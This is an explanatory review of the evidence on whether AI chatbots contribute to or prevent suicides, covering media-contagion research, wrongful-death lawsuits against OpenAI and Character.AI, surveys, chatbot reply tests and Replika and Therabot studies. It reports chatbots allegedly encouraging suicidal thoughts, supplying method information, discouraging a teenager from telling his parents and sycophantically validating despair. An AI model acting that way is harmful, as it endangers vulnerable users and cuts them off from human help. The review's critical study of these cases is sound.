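# Can chatbots cause suicide? The evidence on causation and possible protective effects

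## What it means to say that a chatbot caused a suicide

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, discuss a wide range of subjects. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many people confide in chatbots, sometimes about thoughts of suicide. Some users have died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, while others say a chatbot kept them alive. Researchers, clinicians, companies and bereaved families disagree about what part the conversations played.

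Anyone in distress can reach a person now. In the United States, they can call or text the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline at 988. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123. Elsewhere, a doctor or the local emergency service can help.

People who study or argue about these deaths hold one of three views. Some think chatbots contribute to suicides, and that certain people would still be alive if their conversations had gone differently or had never happened. Others think chatbots prevent suicides, because they answer at hours when nobody else does. A third group doubts both claims and thinks that people in despair talk to whatever is available, and that the outcome would have been the same without the chatbot.

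In *AI Chatbots* (2026), a policy briefing from the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, members of a panel with lived experience say that chatbots are private, always available and can feel less judgmental than people. The charity also warns that chatbots have encouraged suicide and self-harm in some cases. It cites research by Mental Health UK in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. With use that common, some people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect.

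The views are compatible, because a chatbot could help one person through a bad night, deepen another's crisis and make no difference to a third. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often each happens, and the answer depends on what counts as an outcome and as a cause.

### Outcomes and causes

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life. It is far more common than attempting suicide, and most people who attempt suicide survive. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) states that more than 6,000 people die by suicide each year in the UK and the Republic of Ireland, and that tens of thousands more make an attempt. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) cites a US survey that found 9.4 million adults, 4% of the adult population, had seriously considered suicide in the previous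 year.

Evidence of an effect on one of these outcomes does not establish an effect on the others. A chatbot that eases suicidal thoughts in a thousand users might still prevent no deaths. A chatbot could also push someone who already has such thoughts towards acting on them, and a survey of suicidal thoughts would show no change.

The word "cause" is also ambiguous. A sole cause would be enough by itself to bring about a death. A contributory cause is one of several factors, and without it the death would not have happened, or not when it did. Suppose that a person with long-standing depression loses a job, starts drinking heavily, spends several nights talking to a chatbot that agrees that nothing will ever improve, and dies by suicide that week. If the person would have survived the week without the conversations, the conversations were a contributory cause, along with the depression,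 the job loss and the drinking. If the person would have died that week anyway, the conversations were not a cause of the death. Nobody can observe how the week would have gone without the chatbot, so any verdict on a single death relies on a judgement about what would have happened.

A court asks whether a chatbot contributed to one death, while an epidemiologist asks whether chatbots change the rate of deaths in a population. Their answers can differ and both be right. Suppose that in one year chatbots contribute to 50 suicides in a country and prevent 60. An epidemiologist who reports a slight fall in the suicide rate is right, and so are the 50 families who say that a chatbot helped to kill someone they loved. Conversely, if 113 people die by suicide in a month when 100 such deaths were likely, a statistician can be fairly confident that something added about 13 deaths without being able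 to tell which 13 they were.

### How researchers linked words to suicide rates

The idea that words can lead to suicides is much older than chatbots. In 1774, Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero takes his own life, and observers then reported a run of suicides among young men in Europe. Researchers now use "Werther effect" or "suicide contagion" to mean a rise in suicides after media reports or portrayals of suicide. The eighteenth-century evidence is anecdotal. Modern studies compare the number of suicides before and after a news story, and there are now more than 150 studies of the subject.

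Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide epidemiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, and an international team pooled the better studies of media reports on suicide. They included 31 studies and based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. Across 14 studies, which typically tracked suicides for four weeks, suicides in the general population rose by 13% after news of a celebrity's suicide, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data support) of 8% to 18%. When reports named the celebrity's method, deaths by the same method rose by 30%, with an interval of 18% to 44%, across 11 studies.

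Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues write that before-and-after comparisons did not allow them to test causation. They also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, which would make their 13% estimate too high. The estimate fell to 10% when they added the weaker studies, and also when they instead kept only one of three studies about the same actor. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded more firmly that the great majority point to a real causal link.

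The best reason to side with Domaradzki is that suicides by the celebrity's own method rose most, and that suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other public figures (8%). A recession or a change of season might raise suicides in the month a celebrity dies, but there is no reason to expect either to raise deaths by that celebrity's method most. The larger rise after entertainers' deaths is what one would expect if people respond to someone they feel they know. The researchers suggest that a story could do harm if readers identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable answer to difficulties, or learn about a method. The last two do not require a celebrity or a mass audience, and could in principle occur in a private conversation with a chatbot.

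The team found no effect for news about suicide in general: each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change in suicides, and the interval included zero. This result gets less attention than the 13% but matters as much for chatbots. The estimate comes from only five studies, most of them from Taiwan and Hong Kong. The researchers also point out that "news about suicide" combines sensational reports, neutral ones and stories of recovery. If some of these increase suicides and others prevent them, the average may show no effect.

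### Stories that may prevent suicides

The protective counterpart, called the Papageno effect, is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who coped with a suicidal crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to kill himself but lives after others remind him of alternatives. Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments in which volunteers read or watch such a story and then answer questions about their suicidal thoughts. These experiments can establish cause only for suicidal thoughts, not for deaths, and the reductions are small. To test for an effect on deaths, researchers needed a story of recovery that reached millions of people, and the news media seldom carry one.

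On 28 April 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song named after the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). In the song, a caller tells a counsellor that he no longer wants to live; in the video, his life begins to improve after the call. *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" …* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) used the song's release to look for a Papageno effect across the United States.

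The researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted a statistical model to the daily number of suicides in the United States from January 2010 to early April 2017, capturing the trend and the seasonal pattern. They then compared the model's forecast with the actual numbers on the days when the song got the most attention, which they identified by counting Twitter posts that mentioned it. These were the three days after its release, the 28 days after Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards in August 2017, and the three days after the Grammy Awards in January 2018. The model also accounted for other events that might have affected the number of suicides, including the suicides of several well-known people and a Netflix drama that critics had attacked for its portrayal of suicide.

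Over those 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9% (interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a decrease of 5.5% (interval 0.8% to 10.1%).

The result for deaths is fragile, unlike the result for calls, which is solid. The fall in suicides was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the three events, as they had planned in advance, and not for any event alone. When they added two smaller peaks of attention, eight more days in all, the fall was no longer significant. They also could not tell whether the people who called, or who did not die, had heard the song. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues fairly describe the result as "some evidence" of a reduction. We can be more confident that this hugely popular song about suicide did not produce the rise in suicides that follows a celebrity's death.

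### Why chatbots do not fit this method

Studies of celebrity deaths and of Logic's song depend on many people encountering the same words on a known date. Researchers therefore know when to look for a change in the number of suicides and what it would be a response to. Because the audience is so large, a small effect on each person can add up to a visible change in the total. Attention then fades within weeks, so the numbers can return to their earlier trend, which helps researchers distinguish a temporary response from a longer-term change.

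Conversations with chatbots have none of these features. People start using chatbots on different days over several years, so there is no "before" and "after" for a country as a whole. Their use is also continuous and doesn't fade like interest in a song. Twitter provided a rough public measure of exposure to Logic, but chatbot conversations are private, and the records are held by the user and the company. The words also differ for each person, because a chatbot replies to what that person has written. An outage, or an overnight change to the model behind a popular service, would come closer to a dated event, but a study of it would measure the effect of that change rather than the overall effect of chatbots.

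The problem with the 0.2% figure also applies here, because chatbot conversations vary so much. "Chatbot use" is an even looser category than "news about suicide". It covers homework, recipes, flirtation, loneliness and despair, and the replies to despair include both helpful and harmful ones. Even if both kinds of reply had large effects, these could offset each other and leave the national suicide figure flat.

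In the study of Logic's song, the margin of error on the number of suicides was about 208 deaths either way, or nearly 5% of the roughly 4,500 that its model predicted for the 34 days. The study could not have distinguished a smaller change from ordinary day-to-day variation. Yet 1% of US suicides at that time came to about 480 deaths a year, so chatbots could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths annually without a study of this kind detecting it. A longer period would narrow the margin, but drug use, the economy and much else would also change in that time. The absence of a visible jump in national suicide rates since chatbots became popular is therefore weak evidence against either harm or benefit.

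### The rule against a single cause

Research on the Werther effect led health bodies to write advice for journalists, and part of that advice now shapes how people argue about chatbots. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first guidelines in 2000 and has revised them with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). The current edition, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things to do and eight to avoid. Journalists should say where readers can find help and report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts. They should not describe the method or location, quote from notes, give the story undue prominence or keep repeating it. They should also not "oversimplify the reason for a suicide or reduce it to a single factor".

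The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) explains that last rule in its *Ethical reporting guidelines for media*. It says that naming one cause, such as a divorce or a lost job, misleads the public about how suicide comes about and feeds the myth that suicide follows directly from circumstances and can't be prevented. AFSP states that "no one takes their life for a single reason", while Samaritans says more cautiously that "most of the time" no single event or factor leads someone to suicide. The cautious wording is easier to defend, since no study could rule out an exception.

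The Samaritans guidelines of June 2026 do not mention AI or chatbots, although the charity had published its briefing on chatbots four months earlier. *Suicide and The Role of The Media* (Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg, 2026), a short brief for IASP, does not mention AI either, and refers journalists to the 2023 WHO edition. A reporter who covers a death after conversations with a chatbot therefore has to adapt rules written for other kinds of stories. Several are easy to adapt. Samaritans advises against speculating about a "trigger", including one that a witness suggests at an inquest, and against implying a link between deaths that merely have something in common. The guidelines do not explain how to report a lawsuit that is entirely about the part one product played. A reporter cannot leave the product out, but can present it as an alleged factor alongside the others in the person's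 life.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared news coverage before and after the introduction of media guidelines on reporting suicide. It could assess 13 of the 14 WHO recommendations and found clear improvement on three. News items became 56% more likely to give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, 33% more likely to leave out the method, and 16% more likely to avoid attributing suicide to a single factor. The interval for the last figure ran from 2% to 33%, and small studies with favourable results may have inflated the estimate.

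Only three of the studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, counted suicides. Their combined result was a 3% decrease, with an interval from a 16% decrease to an 11% increase, so Scotti Requena and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about deaths. They judge that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm. That is plausible, but it rests more on what the guidelines ask for than on three studies with so wide an interval. Some of the team also helped write the WHO guidelines and carried out several of the studies under review, though they acknowledge only their role in the studies.

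Journalists are rightly advised not to attribute a suicide to a single cause. A chatbot can still be one of several contributory causes, meaning that without it the death would not have happened when it did. In the dispute over chatbots, the advice can be turned into an argument that because suicide has many causes, a chatbot cannot have been the cause and so is not to blame. That reasoning shows only that the chatbot was not the sole cause, which is not enough to clear it of blame.

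Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal (2026), in *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare*, state that no single factor can adequately explain suicide. They also report that about four in ten people who die by suicide in Norway have alcohol in their blood, and they cite a meta-analysis in which the odds of a suicide attempt were nearly seven times higher after drinking. These statements are compatible because a factor can contribute to suicide without fully explaining it. Similarly, they write that shocking events and extreme media exposure may act as triggers for people already at high risk without being the main underlying cause.

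The WHO guidelines that tell journalists not to reduce a suicide to one factor also assume that news reports can contribute to suicides. They aim to prevent the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media coverage. Niederkrotenthaler, who co-led this edition of the guidelines, also led the research in which news reports preceded a 13% rise in deaths. The many causes of a suicide can likewise include a chatbot's replies.

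None of this is evidence that chatbots do contribute. Researchers accept alcohol as a factor because they measured it in many people and compared the results, and they would need the same kind of evidence to accept chatbots as one. Claiming that a chatbot contributed to a particular suicide requires some reason to think that the person would otherwise have lived, or lived longer. A transcript can supply part of that reason, but even a very disturbing one can't by itself establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

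## The case that chatbots contribute to some suicides

Bereaved parents, their lawyers and some psychiatrists argue that chatbots contribute to suicides, though few of them claim that a chatbot is ever the sole cause. They point out that many people in a suicidal crisis are torn about dying, so a great deal depends on how a confidant responds. A friend might argue with them, phone a parent or drive them to a hospital. A chatbot can recommend a helpline, but it can't visit, and the conversation can go on for as long as the user likes. Research on the Werther effect makes it plausible that words alone can add to the danger. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent several of the families, argues that design defects in ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities and made them dependent on it.

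### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that he had become romantically attached to one character and withdrawn from the people around him, and that the company had marketed its product to children even though it was likely to have this effect.

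Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His conversations with ChatGPT had lasted months and included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026). His parents are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Raine v. OpenAI*.

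Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT for months about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist and her parents. ChatGPT repeatedly advised her to get professional help. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found the conversations after Rottenberg's death and wrote about them in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Reiley argues that ChatGPT made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was, and that a human therapist who heard the same things would have had to act on them. She does not accuse ChatGPT of killing her daughter.

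If these accounts are right, Setzer's attachment to a character drew him away from people, ChatGPT's replies pushed Raine towards suicide, and Rottenberg's conversations helped to hide a crisis that others might have noticed. Rottenberg's case is the hardest to design safeguards for, because a chatbot could give sound advice in every reply and still be the reason nobody else found out. All three accounts come from the families, two of them through lawsuits, and none shows whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

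### The companies' answers and the lawsuits

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

If OpenAI describes his earlier suicidal thoughts correctly, ChatGPT did not start them, but it could still have contributed to his death, since most people who have such thoughts never act on them. The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT did not only encourage him, but they also suggest that it detected danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation anyway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI had technology that blocks requests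 for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

Character.AI's main argument in court was that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. A federal judge declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no court will rule on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

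Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', at the end of January 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs are survivors who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the families' lawyers expect the total to reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last years. A separate federal suit is over whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. In April a judge refused to pause it while the state cases proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful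 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more states followed in October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT contributed to any particular death.

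The families have to prove their claims and answer OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the strict rules on defective products. To decide causation, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and conduct generally fails that test if the same harm would have happened anyway. This is close to asking whether the conduct was a contributory cause. But a plaintiff only has to show that this is more likely than not, so a verdict for a family would establish causation with much less certainty than a scientist would want.

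A newer case challenges OpenAI's defence that earlier risk factors explain the deaths. Mathias Habib, 15, died in April 2026 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law, which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. He could still have had earlier problems that nobody knew about, because teenagers hide a lot from their parents and many people who die by suicide have no diagnosis on record.

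### How a conversation could add to the danger

The most commonly proposed mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and endorse what they already believe. It arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that take their side. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, cites an experiment in which a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot left people more sure of themselves in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. Someone who tells a chatbot that nothing will ever improve might likewise come away more certain of it. But the experiment tested only personal conflicts, and sycophancy may not affect despair in the same way.

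A chatbot might also discourage people from telling anyone else, as the Raines allege. In a simulation that Nagata and colleagues describe, 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots went along with a fictional depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Rottenberg's case suggests that the relief of confiding in a chatbot can also remove some of the pressure to confide in a person.

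Chatbots could take the place of human help more generally. The interpersonal theory of suicide holds that people come to want to die when they feel that they belong nowhere and are a burden to others, and become more likely to act once they have acquired the capacity, for instance by growing used to the idea. A review that Nagata and colleagues cite applies each part of the theory to chatbots. Simulated company may crowd out relationships in which the other person also needs something. Reliance on a chatbot may make people less likely to seek help, and repeated talk of suicide may make it seem normal. This argument is so far only theoretical, and it assumes that the user would otherwise have turned to a person, which is not true of everyone.

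Morrin and colleagues are more concerned with gradual harm. They write that clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without a single reply that anyone would call unsafe. The user stays up late to keep talking, sleeps badly, sees less of other people and thinks about little besides the chatbot. Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer, which OpenAI has acknowledged. An abrupt refusal could do harm too. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult, although they concede that no study has shown this harm.

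Families' accounts fit gradual harm better than harm from a single terrible reply. Gradual harm is also harder to disprove, because a transcript full of sensible replies is not evidence against it. Testing for it would require following users over time, but Nagata and colleagues found that most studies had questioned people only once. They conclude that the evidence so far does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

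### News reports, volunteered reports and medical records

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 news articles that linked a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026 and covered 36 separate cases. The researchers could classify the outcome in 61 of the articles, and 35 of those concerned a suicide. Several outlets often reported the same death, so the 35 articles represent fewer than 35 separate suicides.

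Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in eight, and police or medical records in one. A complete chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote but poor evidence of the user's state of mind since, as Morrin and colleagues note, the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Medical records could supply some of the missing information, but few reporters had them. More than half of the articles left the person's psychiatric history unclear, and only four of the 71 offered any alternative explanation.

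Chung and colleagues stress that news reports cannot establish causation, but they see "a credible risk that merits attention" in the similarities between the stories. The stories may be similar partly because lawyers choose cases that resemble ones they think they can win. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Researchers also cannot estimate the risk from these 36 cases without knowing how many people used chatbots in the same way and came to no harm. The articles do describe the harm that researchers should look for.

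Other reports come directly from users and their relatives. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. About half were first-hand. Clinicians who read the accounts found signs of delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal ideation. Four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

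Nobody verified the accounts, and everyone who submitted one already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the collection can't show how often harm occurs. Even within this group, suicidal thoughts may well be undercounted, because the form for relatives listed deaths, delusions and divorce among the harms to tick, but not suicidal thoughts. The 185 reports are more informative about delusions than about suicide, for which they add at most four unverified deaths to those in the news, since some may be the same cases.

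Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who also worked on *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, and his team searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes described possible harm from using one. Clinicians wrote these notes during treatment, so the cases did not reach the researchers through journalists or lawyers. But because clinicians would mention a chatbot only if the subject came up, 38 out of 54,000 is not a rate of harm. The notes also could not show whether the patients would have deteriorated anyway.

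### What teenagers report

In 2026, the *Journal of Adolescence* published Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin's national survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% of respondents said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It is unclear whether these are percentages of all the teenagers surveyed or only of the roughly 60% who had used a chatbot. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, published by Hinduja's own institution, Florida Atlantic University, describes the survey's headline figure, the 47.1% who reported at least one kind of harm, both as a share of all the teenagers and as a share of users. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users. If the smaller figures are also shares of users, about 9% of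 all the teenagers reported encouragement of self-harm and 8% reported encouragement of suicidal thoughts, which would still be very large numbers of children.

The survey did not check the answers against chat logs, so it could not rule out that some teenagers had counted a clumsy reply as encouragement or coaxed a fictional character into saying something dark. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than LGBTQ+ ones. The researchers considered this counterintuitive because earlier studies of online risk had found the opposite for LGBTQ+ youth. Careless or joking answers, a familiar problem in surveys of adolescents, could explain part of it. The survey is good evidence that many teenagers believe a chatbot has encouraged them towards self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but it did not measure whether any of them acted on that encouragement.

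### Tests of chatbot replies

In the newest large test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times each (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They used both the ordinary apps and the direct connection that other companies use to build their own products. The questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer got a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the direct connection. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Direct answers included any reply with specific information on the question, such as advice to call a helpline, so they were not necessarily harmful. The test suggests that much of the protection is built into the apps, and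 that a child who talks to a game character built on the same model may get less of it. But each question began a new conversation, so the results are limited evidence about the long exchanges that worry Morrin and colleagues. They cite a 40-turn evaluation by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed about the same. All these tests measure replies rather than outcomes, because no person at risk reads the answers, so they can't show whether a bad reply does harm or whether a model that passes every test still keeps someone from seeking help.

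### How strong a warning needs to be

Alexandre Hudon, a psychiatrist at the Université de Montréal who worked with Chung on the review of news articles, regards the early cases as a warning signal and compares them to the first reports about thalidomide. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s, and a few doctors then noticed babies with severely shortened limbs. Manufacturers began to withdraw the drug in 1961, before anyone had completed a large study, and more children would have been injured if they had waited for better evidence.

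The comparison with thalidomide is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it makes the evidence on chatbots look stronger than it is. The limb defects were so rare that a handful of cases was strong evidence of a new cause, whereas some suicides among chatbot users would be expected even if chatbots had no effect. A case would be stronger evidence if it had a feature that other suicides lack, such as a belief that the person clearly got from the chatbot. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father believes that ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A full transcript could show whether Habib or the chatbot raised that idea first, and the lawsuits may make such transcripts public.

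Allen Frances, the American psychiatrist who led the work on the fourth edition of the *DSM*, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, accepts that chatbots can help people with milder problems. But he argued in *Psychiatric Times* in 2025 that companies had released them without proper testing for psychiatric harm, and that suicidal people should not use them because chatbots' tendency to validate whatever a user says makes them dangerous for such people. His position does not depend on proof that chatbots have caused deaths. It puts the burden on the companies to show that their products are safe for these users, as a drug maker would have to. Avoiding chatbots is a small loss for a patient who can call a therapist instead, but it could be a serious one for someone who has nobody else to talk to, if chatbots also keep some people alive.

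## The case that chatbots prevent some suicides

A prevented suicide leaves no death for a coroner or court to examine, so most of the evidence that chatbots prevent suicides comes from people who say one stopped them. Stacey Freedenthal, an American clinical social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, collected several of their accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). One woman told the *Boston Globe* that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. A software engineer had told only ChatGPT that she had decided to die, and it answered her reasons with things she had said in earlier conversations. Freedenthal has spoken to more than one person with a story like this and believes them, though she notes that a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax that ChatGPT had written.

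Stories that people choose to post can't show how common such rescues are, so researchers have to start with a group of users and survey them.

### Thirty Replika users

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month. The students responded in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, when Replika combined an early language model with prewritten dialogue. Stanford University researchers recruited them at random by email from a list of the app's users and gave each a $20 gift card. The students completed standard questionnaires on loneliness and on support from other people, then answered 13 open questions about their lives and Replika.

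Nine in ten of the Replika users surveyed scored as lonely on the questionnaire. About half described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 37% reported no benefit. Thirty people, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, although the researchers had not asked about suicide. One of them called Replika "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

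According to the paper's abstract, Replika halted the students' suicidal ideation, but according to the results section, it stopped them from attempting suicide. These outcomes differ because a person can decide against an attempt and still think about suicide. The paper does not show how many of the thirty had been close to an attempt. The researchers did not publish the full answers, to protect participants' privacy, but offer them on reasonable request.

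The thirty were no lonelier than the other participants, but seven of them (23%) reported depression, compared with 6% of the rest. People at risk of suicide would be expected to report more depression, so the difference makes their statements more credible. Still, 23 of the thirty did not report depression. The paper lists no scale of depression or suicidality among its measures, so it can't show how much danger anyone was in.

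The survey also had no comparison group of similar students who did not use Replika. Suicidal crises often pass, and someone who gets through one may credit whatever they were doing at the time. The survey is vulnerable to survivorship bias as well, because anyone who had died could not answer, and students who disliked the app enough to quit in the first month were not eligible.

Even if Replika did help some of the thirty, the help may have come from a prewritten message or a crisis line worker rather than from the AI. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and the app immediately referred users to a crisis line if they typed certain words about depression or suicide.

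The number of lives saved is also probably far below thirty. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*). At that rate, a group of 1,006 people would average one suicide about every seven years. Even if these students faced several times the average risk, all but a few of the thirty who made these statements would probably have lived without Replika, because they would not have attempted suicide or would have survived the attempt.

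### The dispute over the survey

In November 2025 the same journal published a critique by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz, who mainly objected that the paper left out how Replika's maker had marketed the app and how people used it (University of Vermont's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*). They argued that many users came to Replika for romance or sex and so may differ from people who use a chatbot like ChatGPT. They also objected that the lead researcher, Bethanie Maples, had not declared that she runs a company that sells AI tutoring.

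The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a hostile blog post by the critics, reprints the researchers' answer. Maples and her co-authors wrote that marketing was outside their study's scope, that they had contacted Replika only for what an ethics board needed, and that Maples founded her company in 2023, after the survey, and it had no financial link to Replika. They added a declaration about her company. An earlier *Author Correction* (2024) had named a Stanford institute as the funder.

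The critics are right that readers needed to know what kind of app this was. Romantic use mainly limits which other users the result might apply to, and is no reason to disbelieve the thirty students. Attachment may even have been part of what helped them, though it was also dangerous. The 2021 survey was too early to capture how users reacted when Replika cut off erotic role-play in 2023. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, so many were distraught that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted crisis-line numbers.

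A bigger problem is that people have since cited the 3% finding without caveats. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) that a study "with Harvard" in *Nature* showed that Replika can reduce suicidal thoughts. She may have meant this survey, but it came from Stanford, appeared in a much less prominent journal from the same publisher, and did not measure suicidal thoughts before and after people used the app. Elbarbary and colleagues rated the survey "high concern" for bias, yet their abstract gives the 3% figure without a caveat. There appears to be no published replication.

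### Why the thirty statements still count

Anyone who takes the reports of harm seriously has good reason to take these thirty statements seriously too. Neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot, but the statements are in some ways better evidence. They are first-hand and come from a sample of known size, whereas news reports of deaths come from an unknown number of users and often rely on relatives or lawyers. The students also raised the subject themselves, and a direct question about whether Replika had saved their lives would have encouraged grateful users to say yes.

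The sample still came from a list of people who had kept using the app, which biases it towards good reports, just as lawsuits are biased towards bad ones. The statements are strong enough evidence to justify a proper test, but too weak to estimate how many suicide attempts chatbots prevent.

### Trials that mostly leave out suicidal people

Unlike the Replika survey, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) had a comparison group. It tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. In the trial, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder got access to Therabot, and 104 others went on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot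 Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These figures compare users with their own starting point, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst.

Therabot's trial excluded anyone "currently being treated for active suicidality", according to the registration reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. That wording did not exclude people who had suicidal thoughts but were not being treated for them. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal ideation, and corrected 13 of the chatbot's replies. During a high-risk conversation, the app showed a button that connected the user to a crisis line, and a member of staff called or texted, according to Crisis Now. The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by a clinical team, which ChatGPT users don't get. Michael Heinz,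 who led the trial, says that no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health.

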